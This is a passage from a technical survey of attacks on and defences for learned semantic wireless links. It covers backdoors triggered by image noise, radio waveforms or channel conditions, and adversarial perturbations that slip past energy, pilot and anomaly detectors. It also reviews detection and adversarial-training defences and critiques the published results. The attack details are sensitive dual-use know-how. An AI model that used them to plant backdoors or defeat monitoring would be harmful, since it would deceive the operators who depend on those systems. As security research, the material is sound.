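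In SemBugger, a source-data attack, the strength of the trigger determines which of several false outputs the receiver produces. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Polymorphic Backdoor against Semantic Communication via Intensity-Based Poisoning*, train a generator that produces a faint noise pattern for each image. With four targets, the attacker adds the pattern at 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% strength, and the receiver rebuilds a different false picture for each. The attacker trains the generator together with the encoder and decoder, so the attacker is a supplier of trained networks.

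Yang and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data and report a success rate above 99.9% at an SNR of 25 dB, with an average loss of 1.19 dB in the quality of clean pictures. They count an attack as successful if the output is similar enough to a false picture, but the published threshold is three standard deviations below the average similarity for clean transmissions, so almost every clean transmission would pass. The threshold may be a misprint, since older attacks scored only 85% to 97% in the same comparison, but the exact success rate deserves little weight.

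The paper also proposes a defence that applies randomised smoothing to the image, but averages the outputs instead of taking a vote. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and $S$ is the averaged system, then

$$\lVert S(x)-S(x')\rVert_\infty \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}\;\lVert x-x'\rVert_2 .$$

At the experiments' setting of $\sigma=0.25$, the factor is 3.19. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative for triggers longer than 0.31. On a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, changing every value by two steps on the 255-step scale gives a length of 0.43. A second guarantee, that most noisy copies will not produce one of the false pictures, covers somewhat stronger triggers. If 99.9% of the noisy copies of a clean image do not produce a false picture, this guarantee holds within a radius of $0.25\,\Phi^{-1}(0.999)=0.77$, or about 3.5 steps per value.

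### A trigger on a shared channel

*Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, June 2026) simulates an attack that leaves the source images unchanged. Two devices send photographs to one receiver at the same time and on the same frequency, each over 100 channel uses. The receiver gets the sum of the two signals plus noise, and has a separate decoder for each device's label. The attacker transmits a third signal, aiming to change only the label for device 2.

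The trigger is a fixed random waveform. In a poisoned training step, the simulation adds this waveform to the received signal and replaces the correct label for device 2 with the attacker's target. The label for device 1 and both target pictures remain correct. The decoder for device 2 therefore learns to output the attacker's target when the waveform is present, while the decoder for device 1 learns to output the correct label despite it.

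The attacker needs neither gradients nor knowledge of the features, unlike attackers who perturb a decoder after it has been trained. The trigger waveform also does not need a precise phase, because the gain of the attacker's path changes randomly during training and the decoder learns to recognise the trigger however the path rotates it.

The trigger can also be weak. A decoder that compares the received signal with a known pattern of 100 symbols can raise the pattern's power by up to a factor of 100 relative to unrelated signals. A trigger 10 dB below the legitimate signal could therefore have roughly ten times that signal's power after the comparison.

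At an SNR of 20 dB, the attack succeeded at high rates over a broad range of trigger powers and poisoning rates. It weakened when the attacker used less power or poisoned fewer training steps. Device 1 received the target label about 10% of the time, as expected from guessing among ten classes. Averaged over both devices and all the attack settings, clean accuracy fell by only 0.07%. Picture quality fell by about 0.12 dB.

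Timing is the main difficulty for the attacker. If the trigger arrived with a different offset from the one used in training, success dropped almost to chance. This makes sense because a random waveform shifted by even one symbol hardly resembles the original. Sagduyu and colleagues made the attack more tolerant of timing errors by varying the offset during training. With the trigger 10 dB below the signal and a poisoning rate of 10%, training over a range of 5 offsets preserved 94.60% of the success rate achieved with matched timing, and a range of 10 preserved 91.52%. The trigger must still arrive within the trained range, which for 10 offsets is half a microsecond if a channel use lasts 50 nanoseconds.

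The larger obstacle is access to the labels. A transmitter near the receiver can add the waveform to training recordings, but it cannot make the training software give device 2 a false label and device 1 a correct one. The attacker would need an accomplice with access to the labels or the training code. An attacker without an accomplice might instead send the waveform only when device 2 is sending an image of the target class. The labels would then be correct, but the decoder might still learn to associate the waveform with that class. The attacker would have to know when such images were coming. The 2026 study does not test this version of the attack.

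### Training with triggers and correct labels

Sagduyu and colleagues also propose a defence in which training alternates between clean steps, the attacker's poisoned steps and defensive steps. In the defensive steps, the defender adds a trigger waveform but keeps the correct labels and pictures for both devices. This teaches the receiver to treat such waveforms as interference.

The defence reduced the attack's success to near chance at every trigger power and poisoning rate. Clean accuracy was 0.32% higher than in the unattacked system, and picture quality improved by 1.01 dB. Sagduyu and colleagues suggest that the extra disturbances may have helped the networks generalise.

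The defender generates waveforms independently and does not need the attacker's exact one, but does need to know roughly what kind of trigger to expect, here an additive random waveform of suitable power. The defence's success is a little surprising because two independent random waveforms of 100 symbols have almost nothing in common. A large enough decoder could learn to ignore the defender's waveforms and still respond to the attacker's. A test with structured triggers, or with an attacker who anticipates the defence, would show how far the protection extends.

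The defender must also control enough of the training to add these steps. A buyer of a finished network could perhaps retrain it the same way, but the 2026 experiments apply the defence during the attack.

### Channel conditions as triggers

In *A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2025) use the state of the channel as the trigger. The attacker trains the whole system and delivers it to the victim. In each training batch, most images pass through a normal simulated channel, and the networks learn to rebuild them. The rest pass through a channel with a chosen noise level or fading distribution, and the networks learn to produce one fixed false picture.

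In one experiment, the normal SNR was 15 dB and an SNR of -15 dB triggered the attack. The attack succeeded in every test on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and in more than 99% of tests on ImageNet. In a separate experiment on the small photographs, with a trigger at -10 dB, poisoning 1% of the training data gave a success rate of at least 99.9%.

The false picture was often sharper than the real ones. With the largest number of channel uses, small photographs had a quality of about 47 dB at the normal SNR, while the false picture had 57 dB in noise 32 times as strong as the signal. This is possible because the false picture is stored in the decoder's weights rather than sent over the link, so the decoder only has to recognise the condition that triggers it.

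A noise level is easy to recognise from the received power. The encoder always transmits with average power $P$, so the received signal has average power $P+\sigma^2$, which is $1.03P$ at 15 dB and $32.6P$ at -15 dB. Even a much milder trigger of 0 dB is clear, since the received power is $2P$, compared with $1.01P$ at 20 dB. Wan and colleagues used these two levels on a DeepJSCC system and again report complete success. A receiver that automatically rescales its input would remove this clue, though the pattern of the symbols might still reveal the noise.

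Noise and fading occur naturally, so they can trigger the backdoor with no attacker present. Wan and colleagues give the example of a drone that flies from open country, where it has a direct line of sight, into a dense city, where its signal arrives by many reflected paths. If the attacker has trained the system to respond to that kind of fading, the receiver may show a false view with the obstacles missing. An ordinary decoder on a link that had become too noisy would usually produce a visibly poor picture, which would warn the operator.

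An attacker can choose when to activate the trigger by transmitting ordinary Gaussian noise. To lower the SNR from 15 to -15 dB, the noise must arrive with about 32 times the power of the legitimate signal, which is heavy jamming. A trigger at 0 dB needs noise with about the same power as the signal. A milder trigger requires less power but could go off by accident, perhaps during acceptance tests.

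The fading trigger is less well hidden than the noise trigger. When the normal channel had only noise and the trigger was Rayleigh fading, the attack succeeded 99.89% of the time, but the quality of normal pictures fell from 43.3 to 39.3 dB, meaning the mean squared error rose to about two and a half times its earlier value. A classifier still recognised the pictures almost as well, and a buyer with no clean version to compare against might not notice the loss.

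The fading experiment may also make the trigger easier to recognise than it would be on many real links. Wan and colleagues describe the channel as applying a separate random gain to each symbol, so a single image gives the decoder many samples of the fading distribution. With block fading, the decoder gets only one sample, and a receiver that corrects for the gain removes most of the evidence of fading. The study used the noise trigger for a system that makes this correction.

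Compressing the network for an edge device did not remove the backdoor. The attack's success rate stayed near 100% after the experimenters pruned up to 40% of the weights and stored the rest in eight bits each. Wan and colleagues expect joint training with many participants to be a greater obstacle, because averaging many models may dilute one participant's backdoor. On a broadcast link, the trigger could also affect unintended users whose channels happen to meet its condition.

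### Triggers that input inspection misses

Inspecting the encoder's input images can reveal only triggers in the source data, and some of those are faint. Other triggers appear later or have no separate pattern.

| Location of the trigger | What the attacker does during use | Trace in the encoder's input | Trace in the received signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | Changes the scene, the image or the sensed signal | The trigger itself | Altered features |
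| Features from a dishonest device | Changes the features before sending them | None | Altered features |
| Air | Transmits the waveform | None | An added waveform |
| Channel conditions | Nothing, or transmits noise | None | Ordinary noise or fading |

Many established defences also look for a pattern in the input. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pixel pattern that produces the target output, while STRIP overlays other patterns on an input to disturb a possible trigger. Wan and colleagues point out that neither method can find a trigger that consists of a noise level or a fading distribution. Another method removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. Wan and colleagues argue that this could harm the system, because the neurons that respond to a bad channel also help it cope with noise.

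They propose testing the decoder's behaviour instead, in a procedure they call noise titration. The tester feeds the decoder pure Gaussian noise, increases its strength $r$ step by step, and passes the outputs to an ordinary image classifier. For each strength, the tester records the share of outputs that the classifier labels with a confidence above a threshold $\chi$:

$$\pi_r^\chi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{confidence}_i>\chi\big].$$

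A clean decoder turns noise into a shapeless picture, and the classifier is rarely confident about it. A backdoored decoder starts to produce its stored false picture once the noise is strong enough, so the share rises towards 1. Wan and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.8. The owner of the receiver can run the test before putting the system into service, without the original training data or any knowledge of the false picture.

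The test depends on the classifier, whose confidence may stay low if the false picture shows something outside its classes, such as an empty corridor. A tester could also check whether the decoder keeps returning the same clear picture, which would be suspicious whatever it showed. Wan and colleagues add that an attacker might train the backdoor to evade the test, and that the test does not remove a backdoor it finds.

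Noise titration may also miss the fading trigger. In the experiments, a decoder with this trigger gave the false picture less than 10% of the time on a channel with noise alone, at every noise level tested. To find the trigger, a tester would have to send images through many simulated fading channels, including the one the attacker chose.

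## Detecting an attack from either end of the link

Noise titration tests a decoder before it goes into service. Once the system is running, neither end has data from the whole chain. The edge device has the image it recorded and the features it sent, but no record of what arrived, while the receiver has only what arrived.

### What each end can observe

After a sensing-input attack, the device correctly encodes a false image. It transmits at its usual power, and any digital packets it sends carry a valid authentication tag. Checks on power, packet format and origin therefore pass, and only the content can reveal the attack. A person may notice, or data from another sensor may show, that the image does not match the scene. The features may also be unusual for this encoder.

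After a radio attack on the receiver, the device's image and features are clean, and an inspection of the device finds nothing. The evidence is in the difference between what arrived and what the device sent:

$$y - hz = n + qa.$$

Without an attack, the difference between $y$ and $z$ is just the noise $n$. Neither party can calculate this difference, because the device lacks $y$ and the receiver lacks $z$. Most tests for receiver-input attacks are therefore designed to give the receiver some substitute for $z$.

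If an attacker tampers with the features inside the transmitter, the recorded image is still clean and the link adds only noise, so the mismatch is between two stages of the device's own software.

### Measuring energy

The simplest test compares the energy of the received signal with its expected value. In the example with 40 symbols, the signal has energy 40 and the noise adds 4 on average, so the receiver expects 44. With $N$ symbols, the variance of this measurement is

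$$4\sigma^2\lVert z\rVert^2 + 2N\sigma^4 = 16 + 0.8 = 16.8,$$

which gives a standard deviation of 4.1.

The aligned attack with a power of 4 changes the class component from $+1$ to $-1$. The other features still have energy 39, so the signal energy is $39 + (-1)^2 = 40$, as before. In Gaussian noise, the distribution of the received energy depends on the noise-free signal only through its energy. The test therefore raises an alarm equally often with and without the attack, at any threshold.

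White jamming of equal power raises the mean energy by 4, or about one standard deviation. With a threshold that gives false alarms on 1% of clean transmissions, the receiver detects this jamming from a single transmission about 15% of the time. Averaging over 100 transmissions would make the jamming obvious, but only if the receiver has an accurate estimate of the channel gain. A 5% error in the estimated amplitude also changes the expected energy by 4, and averaging does not remove the error if it persists.

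The aligned attack stays hidden only for images of the first class. In general, a perturbation $s$ changes the signal energy by

$$\lVert z+s\rVert^2 - \lVert z\rVert^2 = 2z^\top s + \lVert s\rVert^2.$$

If the attacker sends the same waveform during an image of the second class, the class component goes from $-1$ to $-3$ and the energy rises by 8, about two standard deviations. If both classes are equally common, an attacker who cannot predict the class raises the average energy by 4, the same increase as the white jammer causes.

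*Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who plans for such tests. The attacker limits the strength of the perturbation in each feature to get past energy monitors. The attacker's generator is also trained to fool a second network, which is trained to distinguish the perturbations from Gaussian noise. This leaves little for a test for unusual noise patterns to detect. The perturbation still adds power on average, so a receiver that knows its noise level precisely could detect the attack over many transmissions.

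### Attacks that look like honest signals

The aligned attack in the example can defeat more than an energy test. The altered signal is exactly what the device would send for a second-class image with the same other features. If such an image is plausible, no test on the received signal alone can expose the attack.

Information theorists study this problem as keyless authentication, in which the receiver must either decode the right message or raise an alarm. *Keyless Authentication for AWGN Channels* (Graves, Beemer and colleagues, 2021) explains why a deterministic encoder is vulnerable. An attacker who knows the device is sending the codeword $x(M)$ can transmit $x(a) - x(M)$. The two signals add up to $x(a)$, a valid codeword for a different message.

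The proposed remedy is for the encoder to add its own randomness. To forge a message, the attacker has to cancel this randomness, but cannot do so completely because they receive the transmission through noise. The receiver looks for the randomness that remains. For long codes, the method barely reduces the data rate and needs no secret key, even against an attacker with unlimited power who knows the message. It requires the attacker's view of the signal to be noisy, which is reasonable for an outsider with an antenna but not for a man in the middle on a digital network, who reads the features exactly.

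In *Authentication over Arbitrarily Varying Channels with Causal Adversaries*, Bakshi, Dey and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who sees each symbol the receiver gets and then chooses how to disturb the next one. Once the symbols give a partial idea of the message, the attacker guesses the message, picks a decoy and makes the rest of the signal look like an honest transmission of the decoy. They prove that on some channels this attack has a guaranteed chance of success that does not shrink as the code gets longer. The guaranteed chance is small, below 1% when the channel has two possible outputs.

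Random encoding helps detect attacks on some of these channels. An attacker who can flip bits can turn any known codeword into another, but cannot turn a random bit into a chosen bit without knowing its value. Bakshi and colleagues also prove that, with random encoding, any channel that permits detection permits it at the full normal data rate.

Most learned links use deterministic encoders, so an attacker who knows $z$ can overwrite it in the same way. Adding noise at the encoder alone would not give these guarantees, because they depend on specially constructed codes and long blocks, while a learned link may send only 20 or 40 symbols.

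### Known symbols

Radio links already include pilots, which are known symbols used to measure the channel. When the receiver subtracts the known signal, only noise and any attack remain. In the example, 40 known symbols would leave a noise energy of 4 with a standard deviation of 0.9. An attack with a power of 4 would double the mean, a shift of 4.5 standard deviations. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the receiver would detect the aligned attack about 86% of the time and white jamming about 82% of the time.

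*Jamming Detection in Massive MIMO Systems* (2017) uses pilots that the base station has not assigned to any user. The signal along these unused pilots should contain only noise, so anything more suggests a jammer.

The weakness of relying on pilots is that an attacker who knows when they occur can stop transmitting during them. Marti, Kölle and Studer (2022), in *Mitigating Smart Jammers in Multi-User MIMO*, simulated this with 32 users, a base station with 128 antennas, and a jammer 30 dB stronger than the average user. The base station used ten samples in which the users were silent to estimate how the jammer's signal was distributed across the 128 antennas, then removed everything with that distribution. Against a jammer that transmitted continuously, the loss was less than 2 dB compared with having no jammer. When the jammer stayed silent for those ten samples, the error rate was the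 same as with no protection.

Marti and colleagues instead jointly estimate the jammer's signature, the channels and the data from the whole transmission. The jammer can choose when to transmit but cannot immediately change the path from its antenna to the base station. This approach needs a receiver with several antennas. Their algorithms also use prior knowledge of the transmitted symbols, and one relies on a fixed constellation, which an analogue learned link lacks.

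A jammer can also exploit pilots instead of avoiding them. In *Mitigating Smart Jammers in MU-MIMO via Joint Channel Estimation and Data Detection* (2022), a jammer that sent one user's pilot sequence at 25 dB higher power was mistaken for that user, and the algorithm could not identify its signature. The algorithm did expose a jammer that sent a mixture of several users' pilots. The paper suggests encrypted pilots as one remedy. Placing pilots at secret positions among the features would prevent an outsider from knowing when to be silent, but both measures require a shared key.

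Pilots cannot reveal a sensing-input attack, because the device generates them without using the image.

### Sending the features twice

A device can also transmit its features twice and let the receiver subtract one copy from the other. If the channel gain has not changed, the features cancel, so the receiver does not need to know them. The table shows the change in mean energy for this test and the two earlier ones in the 40-symbol example, with the number of standard deviations in brackets. The altered image is the one with pixel changes of 0.06, processed by a hard-limited encoder.

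| Energy measured | Mean without attack | White jamming | Aligned attack | Altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received signal | 44 | +4 (1.0) | 0 | 0 |
| Received signal minus known signal | 4 | +4 (4.5) | +4 (4.5) | 0 |
| First copy minus second copy | 8 | +8 (4.5) | 0 | 0 |

White jamming differs between the two copies, so it remains after subtraction. An aligned attacker can send the same waveform both times, and it cancels along with the features. To prevent this, the device could reverse the signs of some symbols in the second copy according to a secret pattern. Restoring the signs at the receiver then scrambles the attacker's waveform, so the attack raises the mean energy by about 8. Repetition doubles the number of channel uses, which gives up much of the benefit of compression.

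Repeating only the transmissions that seem to have failed uses fewer resources. Conventional links do this when the decoded bits fail an error check, a method called hybrid automatic repeat request (HARQ). *Joint Source-Channel-Check Coding with HARQ for Reliable Semantic Communications* (2026) points out that bit-error checks suit learned features badly, because the features can tolerate some wrong bits. Some newer schemes instead estimate the quality of the received data without access to the original. In *Semantic HARQ for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a separate network at the receiver checks the reconstructed text for remaining errors in meaning and selects the feedback to send.

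Such a network may work well for errors caused by noise, which often leave visible damage, but an attacker can aim for an output that is plausible and wrong. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* warns that an attacker can lower quality gradually without triggering a retransmission. The selective attack by Nan and colleagues, which changed labels and hardly affected the pictures, would probably also pass a check on picture quality.

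### A protected summary of the features

The device can send a short summary of its features over a separate, better-protected link, and the receiver can compare this summary with what arrived on the main link. *SignDeepSC* (Alhaj, Tajeddine and Sarieddeen, 2026) develops such a summary, called a semantic signature, for a system that transmits sentences. The signature adds 3.3% to the data sent for a sentence of 30 words or word parts. The decoder uses it to repair the received features, not to raise an alarm, but a receiver could also compare it with a signature computed from those features.

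The signature summarizes 3,840 feature values in only 128 numbers, so many small changes to the features don't affect it, just as many pixel changes don't affect an encoder's features. An attacker who knew how the device computes the signature could look for harmful changes that leave it unaffected.

The method also depends on the security of the separate link that carries the signature. When Alhaj and colleagues let a white-box PGD attacker make small changes to the signature as well, the similarity between the original and received text fell from 0.238 to 0.050 on BLEU-4, a score from 0 to 1 based on shared word sequences. Encrypting and authenticating the signature would add little overhead because it is short. Neither step would help against a sensing-input attack, because the device would compute a valid signature from the false data.

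### Comparing receivers and sensors

A radio perturbation reaches two receivers through different channels. In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, a perturbation designed for one receiver had no effect on another, so comparing their outputs would have exposed the attack. However, a single perturbation designed for both channels fooled both receivers at once. This method pushes both classifiers towards the same wrong class, so their outputs can match even when both are wrong. The attacker needs to know both channels and both received signals, which is a strong assumption. Each extra receiver at a different location makes the attack harder.

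Comparing receivers doesn't help detect an attack on the sensing input, because they all get the same false features. A second sensor can help if the attack doesn't affect it too. For example, a sticker that works from directly in front of one camera may have little effect on a camera to the side. *CP-Guard+* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) mentions a similar method for lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Equipment for creating false lidar readings usually targets one vehicle at a time, so comparing that vehicle's scans with those from neighbouring vehicles can reveal the false readings.

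Hu and colleagues study cars that share features to see more of the road. A car may be malicious, or someone may alter its features in transit. Earlier defences compared the objects that different groups of cars detected, which meant running the detection network several times. Hu and colleagues align the received features and the receiving car's own to the same position, subtract the received features from the car's own, and train a classifier to recognise malicious differences.

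This is difficult because honest cars also disagree. Cars share information to learn about things their own sensors cannot see, so a pedestrian behind a parked van should produce a large difference. Hu and colleagues note that changing traffic scenes can cause many false alarms and that malicious features closely resemble normal ones, so their training method tries to move the two groups further apart. Two fixed cameras in the same room would disagree less often because their views change less.

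### Looking for unusual features

If the receiver has no reference, it can learn what normal signals look like and flag exceptions. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019) did this for a radio signal classifier in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*. They considered amplitude an unreliable test over the air because it depends on distance and other unknown channel effects. They used the ratio of peak to average power instead, because a constant gain doesn't change it.

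Their test checked whether a batch of signals had the same distribution of this ratio as normal signals of the same type. With 200 signals per batch, it separated normal signals from FGSM-perturbed ones for all four modulation types. With 50, it failed to detect the attack on 16-QAM ($p = 0.24$). It also gave $p = 0.0044$ for two batches of clean BPSK signals, which would count as a false alarm at the usual 5% level. A second test, on the spread of the classifier's output probabilities, separated normal and perturbed signals more clearly. Because the tests compare batches, they are suited to detecting an attacker who transmits continuously, but would miss an intruder who needs only one false "empty room" result.

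Adding checks on a single transmission usually makes an attack harder without ruling it out. In the 40-symbol example, suppose the device also sent the class score along a second direction and the receiver raised an alarm if the two scores disagreed. The attacker could reverse both scores with a total power of 8 instead of 4, or 3 dB more.

### A detector that allows for noise

*Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (Yousefi and Debroy, 2026) presents a detector that judges each set of features separately. The detector runs on the edge server, the receiver in this system, and checks the features before the server processes them further. It needs neither the weights of the classification network nor examples of attacks.

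They first measured how noise affects an ordinary anomaly detector. On clean features, it caught 94.5% of attacks and raised false alarms on 0.4% of normal features. With noise on the link, it caught 95.8%, but false alarms rose to 30.1%. Noise can therefore make a detector almost unusable while barely affecting the task. In separate tests, severe noise reduced the classifier's accuracy by only 0.57 percentage points.

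Their detector uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a short code and rebuilds it. It trains only on normal features, collected in a period when the designers assume there is no attack. Each new set of features $v$ then gets four scores:

- the reconstruction error, $\lVert v-\hat v\rVert^2$, where $\hat v$ is the rebuilt version;
- the distance between its code and the codes expected for normal features;
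- the median of the individual errors $|v_i-\hat v_i|$;
- the median absolute deviation of those errors, which measures their spread.

A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the scores of normal features, and anything outside it counts as an attack.

The last two scores, both medians, make the detector noise-aware. Yousefi and Debroy model the noise as short bursts that badly corrupt a few features. One huge error can dominate the total reconstruction error but hardly moves a median, while an attack that changes many features at once does move it. Gaussian noise disturbs every feature, so both medians would rise with the noise level. A receiver on an ordinary AWGN link would probably have to train the detector for each SNR or give it the SNR as an input.

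The attacker in the tests is a man in the middle who intercepts the features but doesn't know the classification network. The attacker trains their own variational autoencoder, encodes the intercepted features with it, moves the resulting code towards another code, and forwards the features decoded from the modified code.

Yousefi and Debroy plot the detection and false-alarm rates as curves and give exact values for balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of normal features accepted. The next table lists balanced accuracy for strong attacks; 50% is equivalent to guessing. The final column gives the share of attacks missed plus the false-alarm rate, a sum that follows directly from the balanced accuracy.

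| Network, split point and noise | Balanced accuracy | Missed attacks plus false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19, layer 18, severe | 99.0% | 2% |
| VGG19, layer 20, moderate | 84.5% | 31% |
| VGG19, layer 20, severe | 72.9% | 54% |
| VGG19, layer 20, extreme | 54.2% | 92% |
| AlexNet, layer 10, severe | 58.8% | 82% |
| MobileNet, layer 40, extreme | 89.6% | 21% |

The detector beat a version without the noise scores in most settings, but its results depend heavily on the network and where it is split. Yousefi and Debroy attribute the weak results at deep layers to altered features that look more like normal ones.

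Even the better results could mean many false alarms in practice. Suppose the 31% is split equally between missed attacks and false alarms, and one transmission in a thousand is an attack. Then only about 0.5% of the alarms would be for real attacks.

The detector may also do less well against other attacks. The attacker in the experiments did not know about it and could not test features against it. An attacker who knew about it could add the four scores to their training objective. The attack was also rather crude. When the attacker passed the features through their autoencoder without moving the code, the attack still succeeded 83% of the time at an early layer of AlexNet and 97% of the time at one of MobileNet. The detector may partly be recognising poor reconstructions, which a PGD perturbation would not produce.

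The published scores are also inconsistent with the stated test set, in which 30% of the samples are attacks. For VGG19 at layer 20 under moderate noise, the accuracy and F1 score (which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are genuine) can both be correct only if attacks make up more than half of the samples.

Checking one set of features took between 6.5 and 47 milliseconds on a server with a graphics card, which is fast enough for many cameras. The experiments do not include sensing-input attacks, which would be a different test because the encoder itself produces the features from the altered image.

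### Acting without knowing which end is under attack

A receiver can respond to suspicious results without first finding their cause. In Fallahreyhani and colleagues' TwinViT design, the receiver estimates only how severe the corruption is, without being given the type or strength of the attack. Their adaptive controller, also from October 2026, tries to infer where the attack is.

After each image, a small network estimates the probabilities of no attack, an attack on the source image, an attack on the channel, and an attack on both. Its inputs are the received energy, the SNR, statistics of the rebuilt image, and three measures of the classifier's confidence. It learns from labelled examples of all four situations, and its weights then stay fixed.

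The controller combines this estimate with its uncertainty, the channel quality and a memory of earlier transmissions. It then chooses three settings for the next image:

- the transmit power, from 0.05 to 1 watt;
- the number of transmitted symbols, from 128 to 384;
- the number of purification steps, from 0 to 20, in which a diffusion model tries to remove the attack's effects from the rebuilt image.

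The estimate is available only after the receiver has processed an image, so the controller has to choose the settings for the first attacked image without it. In the simulations, an attack situation lasts almost seven images on average, which gives the controller time to respond.

Knowing where an attack enters is useful because the settings do not help equally against both attacks. Doubling the transmit power lowers the attack-to-signal ratio of a radio attack by 3 dB, but if the image is false, it only delivers the false features more reliably. Purification at the receiver may help in either case, though it uses far more energy than the radio.

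Fallahreyhani and colleagues train the controller to use as little energy as possible while limiting the average loss, the delay, and the average loss in the worst tenth of image sequences. They compared it with a system that always used full power, the most symbols and 15 purification steps. Under the strongest image attack, the controller classified 60% of images correctly and the full-power system 50%. Under the strongest radio attack, the controller classified 52% correctly and the full-power system 40%. The controller used about 10% less energy in both cases, according to a model they did not calibrate against real hardware.

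That energy figure corresponds to an average of 13 to 14 purification steps per image. The controller therefore used slightly fewer steps than the fixed system and no more power or symbols, so its advantage probably comes from varying the number of steps from image to image. Its worst-case loss stayed within the limit of 0.40 under the image attack (0.38) but slightly exceeded it under the radio attack (0.42).

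Estimating the attack's location seems to help, since a version without the estimate finished training above the worst-case limit, but Fallahreyhani and colleagues do not report how often the estimate is right. The attackers knew the transmission system and optimised their perturbations through the purifier, but they aimed to raise the task loss, not to mislead the estimator. A more careful attacker could leave the received energy unchanged, as in the 40-symbol example, and try to make the classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. Most of the estimator's inputs would then look normal. The estimator also trains on simultaneous attacks at both ends, but the experiments include no separate results for them.

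## Defences and the attack points they cover

A receiver that correctly suspects an attack still has to work out the right answer. Designers can prepare for this by changing how they train the networks, what the device sends, how the receiver processes the signal, or how they design the link and the sensors. Each measure acts at one point in the system, and an attacker who enters elsewhere may bypass it.

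### Training on attacked examples

In adversarial training, the designer attacks the networks while they are learning and trains them to give the right answer anyway. Let $v$ be the values at the point where the designer adds the perturbation (pixels, features or received symbols), and let $D$ be everything after that point. The objective is

$$\min_{f,\,g}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\beta)\,L\big(D(v)\big)+\beta\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(D(v+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

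The inner maximum is the strongest attack within the budget. PGD approximates it anew for every batch because training keeps changing the networks. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the attacked examples count. Five steps of PGD add about five forward and backward passes through $D$, so training takes several times as long, but the finished network runs as fast as before.

The layers before $v$ never process a perturbed input in this kind of training. In September 2026, Slim and colleagues tested how much this matters in a system that transmits sentences. An embedding layer turns each word or word part into 128 numbers. Three Transformer layers, which they call the encoder, turn these into 128 features that reflect the whole sentence, and a channel encoder compresses the features to 16 numbers for transmission. They attacked the system with PGD after each of these stages, changing each value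 by up to 0.3, and trained separate versions with perturbations at each point ($\beta = 0.5$). The attacker changes values inside the transmitter and adds no signal over the air, so the study does not measure protection against an outside transmitter.

The score is BLEU-1, roughly the share of received words that match the original sentence. The table gives results for European Parliament transcripts at an SNR of 9 dB without fading. The first row contains scores, and the other two contain changes from those scores.

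| | No attack | Attack on embedding | Attack on encoder output | Attack on channel-encoder output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | about 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Trained at the embedding | −0.086 | +0.149 | +0.615 | −0.073 |
| Trained at the encoder output | −0.26 | −0.444 | +0.537 | no real gain |

Training at the embedding protected the encoder output even better than training at the encoder output did. A perturbed embedding produces perturbed features as it passes through the encoder, so this method trains every later layer on perturbed inputs. Training at the encoder output doesn't train the encoder this way, and an attack on the embedding then reduced the score to about 0.27. The change was even larger on UK Parliament transcripts, at −0.587.

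Part of that loss comes from the defence itself, which lowered the score by 0.26 without any attack. But the system also became more sensitive to the embedding attack, which lowered the score by about 0.29 in the undefended system and about 0.47 in the encoder-trained one. One possible reason is that the encoder learned to produce larger features. Because the perturbation limit is fixed at 0.3, larger features can make perturbations at the encoder's output matter less, but they could also amplify the effect of a change to the embedding. Slim and colleagues leave testing this explanation to future work.

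A version trained with perturbations at both the embedding and the encoder output kept comparable gains under encoder attacks and avoided most of the failure under embedding attacks. Training at the embedding alone already helped at both points and lost only 0.086 on clean sentences, so the joint version is not clearly better. Rayleigh fading shrank both gains and losses. The encoder-trained system's gain fell from 0.537 to 0.155, and its loss under embedding attacks fell from 0.444 to 0.066.

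Training at the channel-encoder output had almost no downside but gained at most 0.021, because attacks there did little harm even without it. This is the attack point closest to the radio link, but the result does not show that the link is safe. The transmitted values have an average power of 1, so a change of 0.3 in each has a power of 0.09, which is about 10.5 dB below the signal and slightly weaker than the noise at an SNR of 9 dB. An outside attacker might well transmit at higher power.

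The defence did badly when the same kind of system classified sentences as positive or negative. The undefended versions were 83% to 88% accurate. Three of the four defended versions gave the same answer to every sentence, so they were only 49% to 50% accurate. Only the version trained at the channel-encoder output still worked, with 84% to 89% accuracy. Under an embedding attack, that version did worse than the undefended system, by 5 to 11 percentage points on one dataset and about 31 on the other.

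The training objective may explain the collapse. A two-class network that ignores its input and gives each class a probability of one half has a loss of $\ln 2 = 0.69$, with or without an attack. A network that is perfect on clean sentences but has a loss of $A$ under attack averages $A/2$, so ignoring the input gives a lower loss when $A$ is above 1.39. In reconstruction, ignoring the input gives a much higher loss, because the network has to choose among thousands of words. Slim and colleagues conjecture that four or more classes, or a limit of 0.1 or less, would prevent the collapse. The explanation fits less well for training at the encoder output, where attacks barely affected the finished classifiers, although a network early in training may be easier to overwhelm.

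A designer who looked only at robustness could fail to notice that a detector always reports an empty room, because such a detector never changes its answer under attack.

These text attacks all shift the embedding by fractions that no typed sentence could produce. None of them replaces words, and Slim and colleagues exclude word substitutions from their study. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* describes a form of adversarial training that uses changes that preserve the meaning, instead of changes within a numerical limit. Such changes would be closer to what someone can do to a text before it reaches the device.

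Protecting the input also does not always protect later points. In the TwinViT paper, Fallahreyhani and colleagues trained an image link on perturbed images. This helped substantially against PGD on the image but gave only limited protection against a waveform added after the encoder. The decoder was trained only on the feature changes that a perturbed image can cause, whereas a radio attacker can change the received signal in any direction.

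### Dropping sensitive features before transmission

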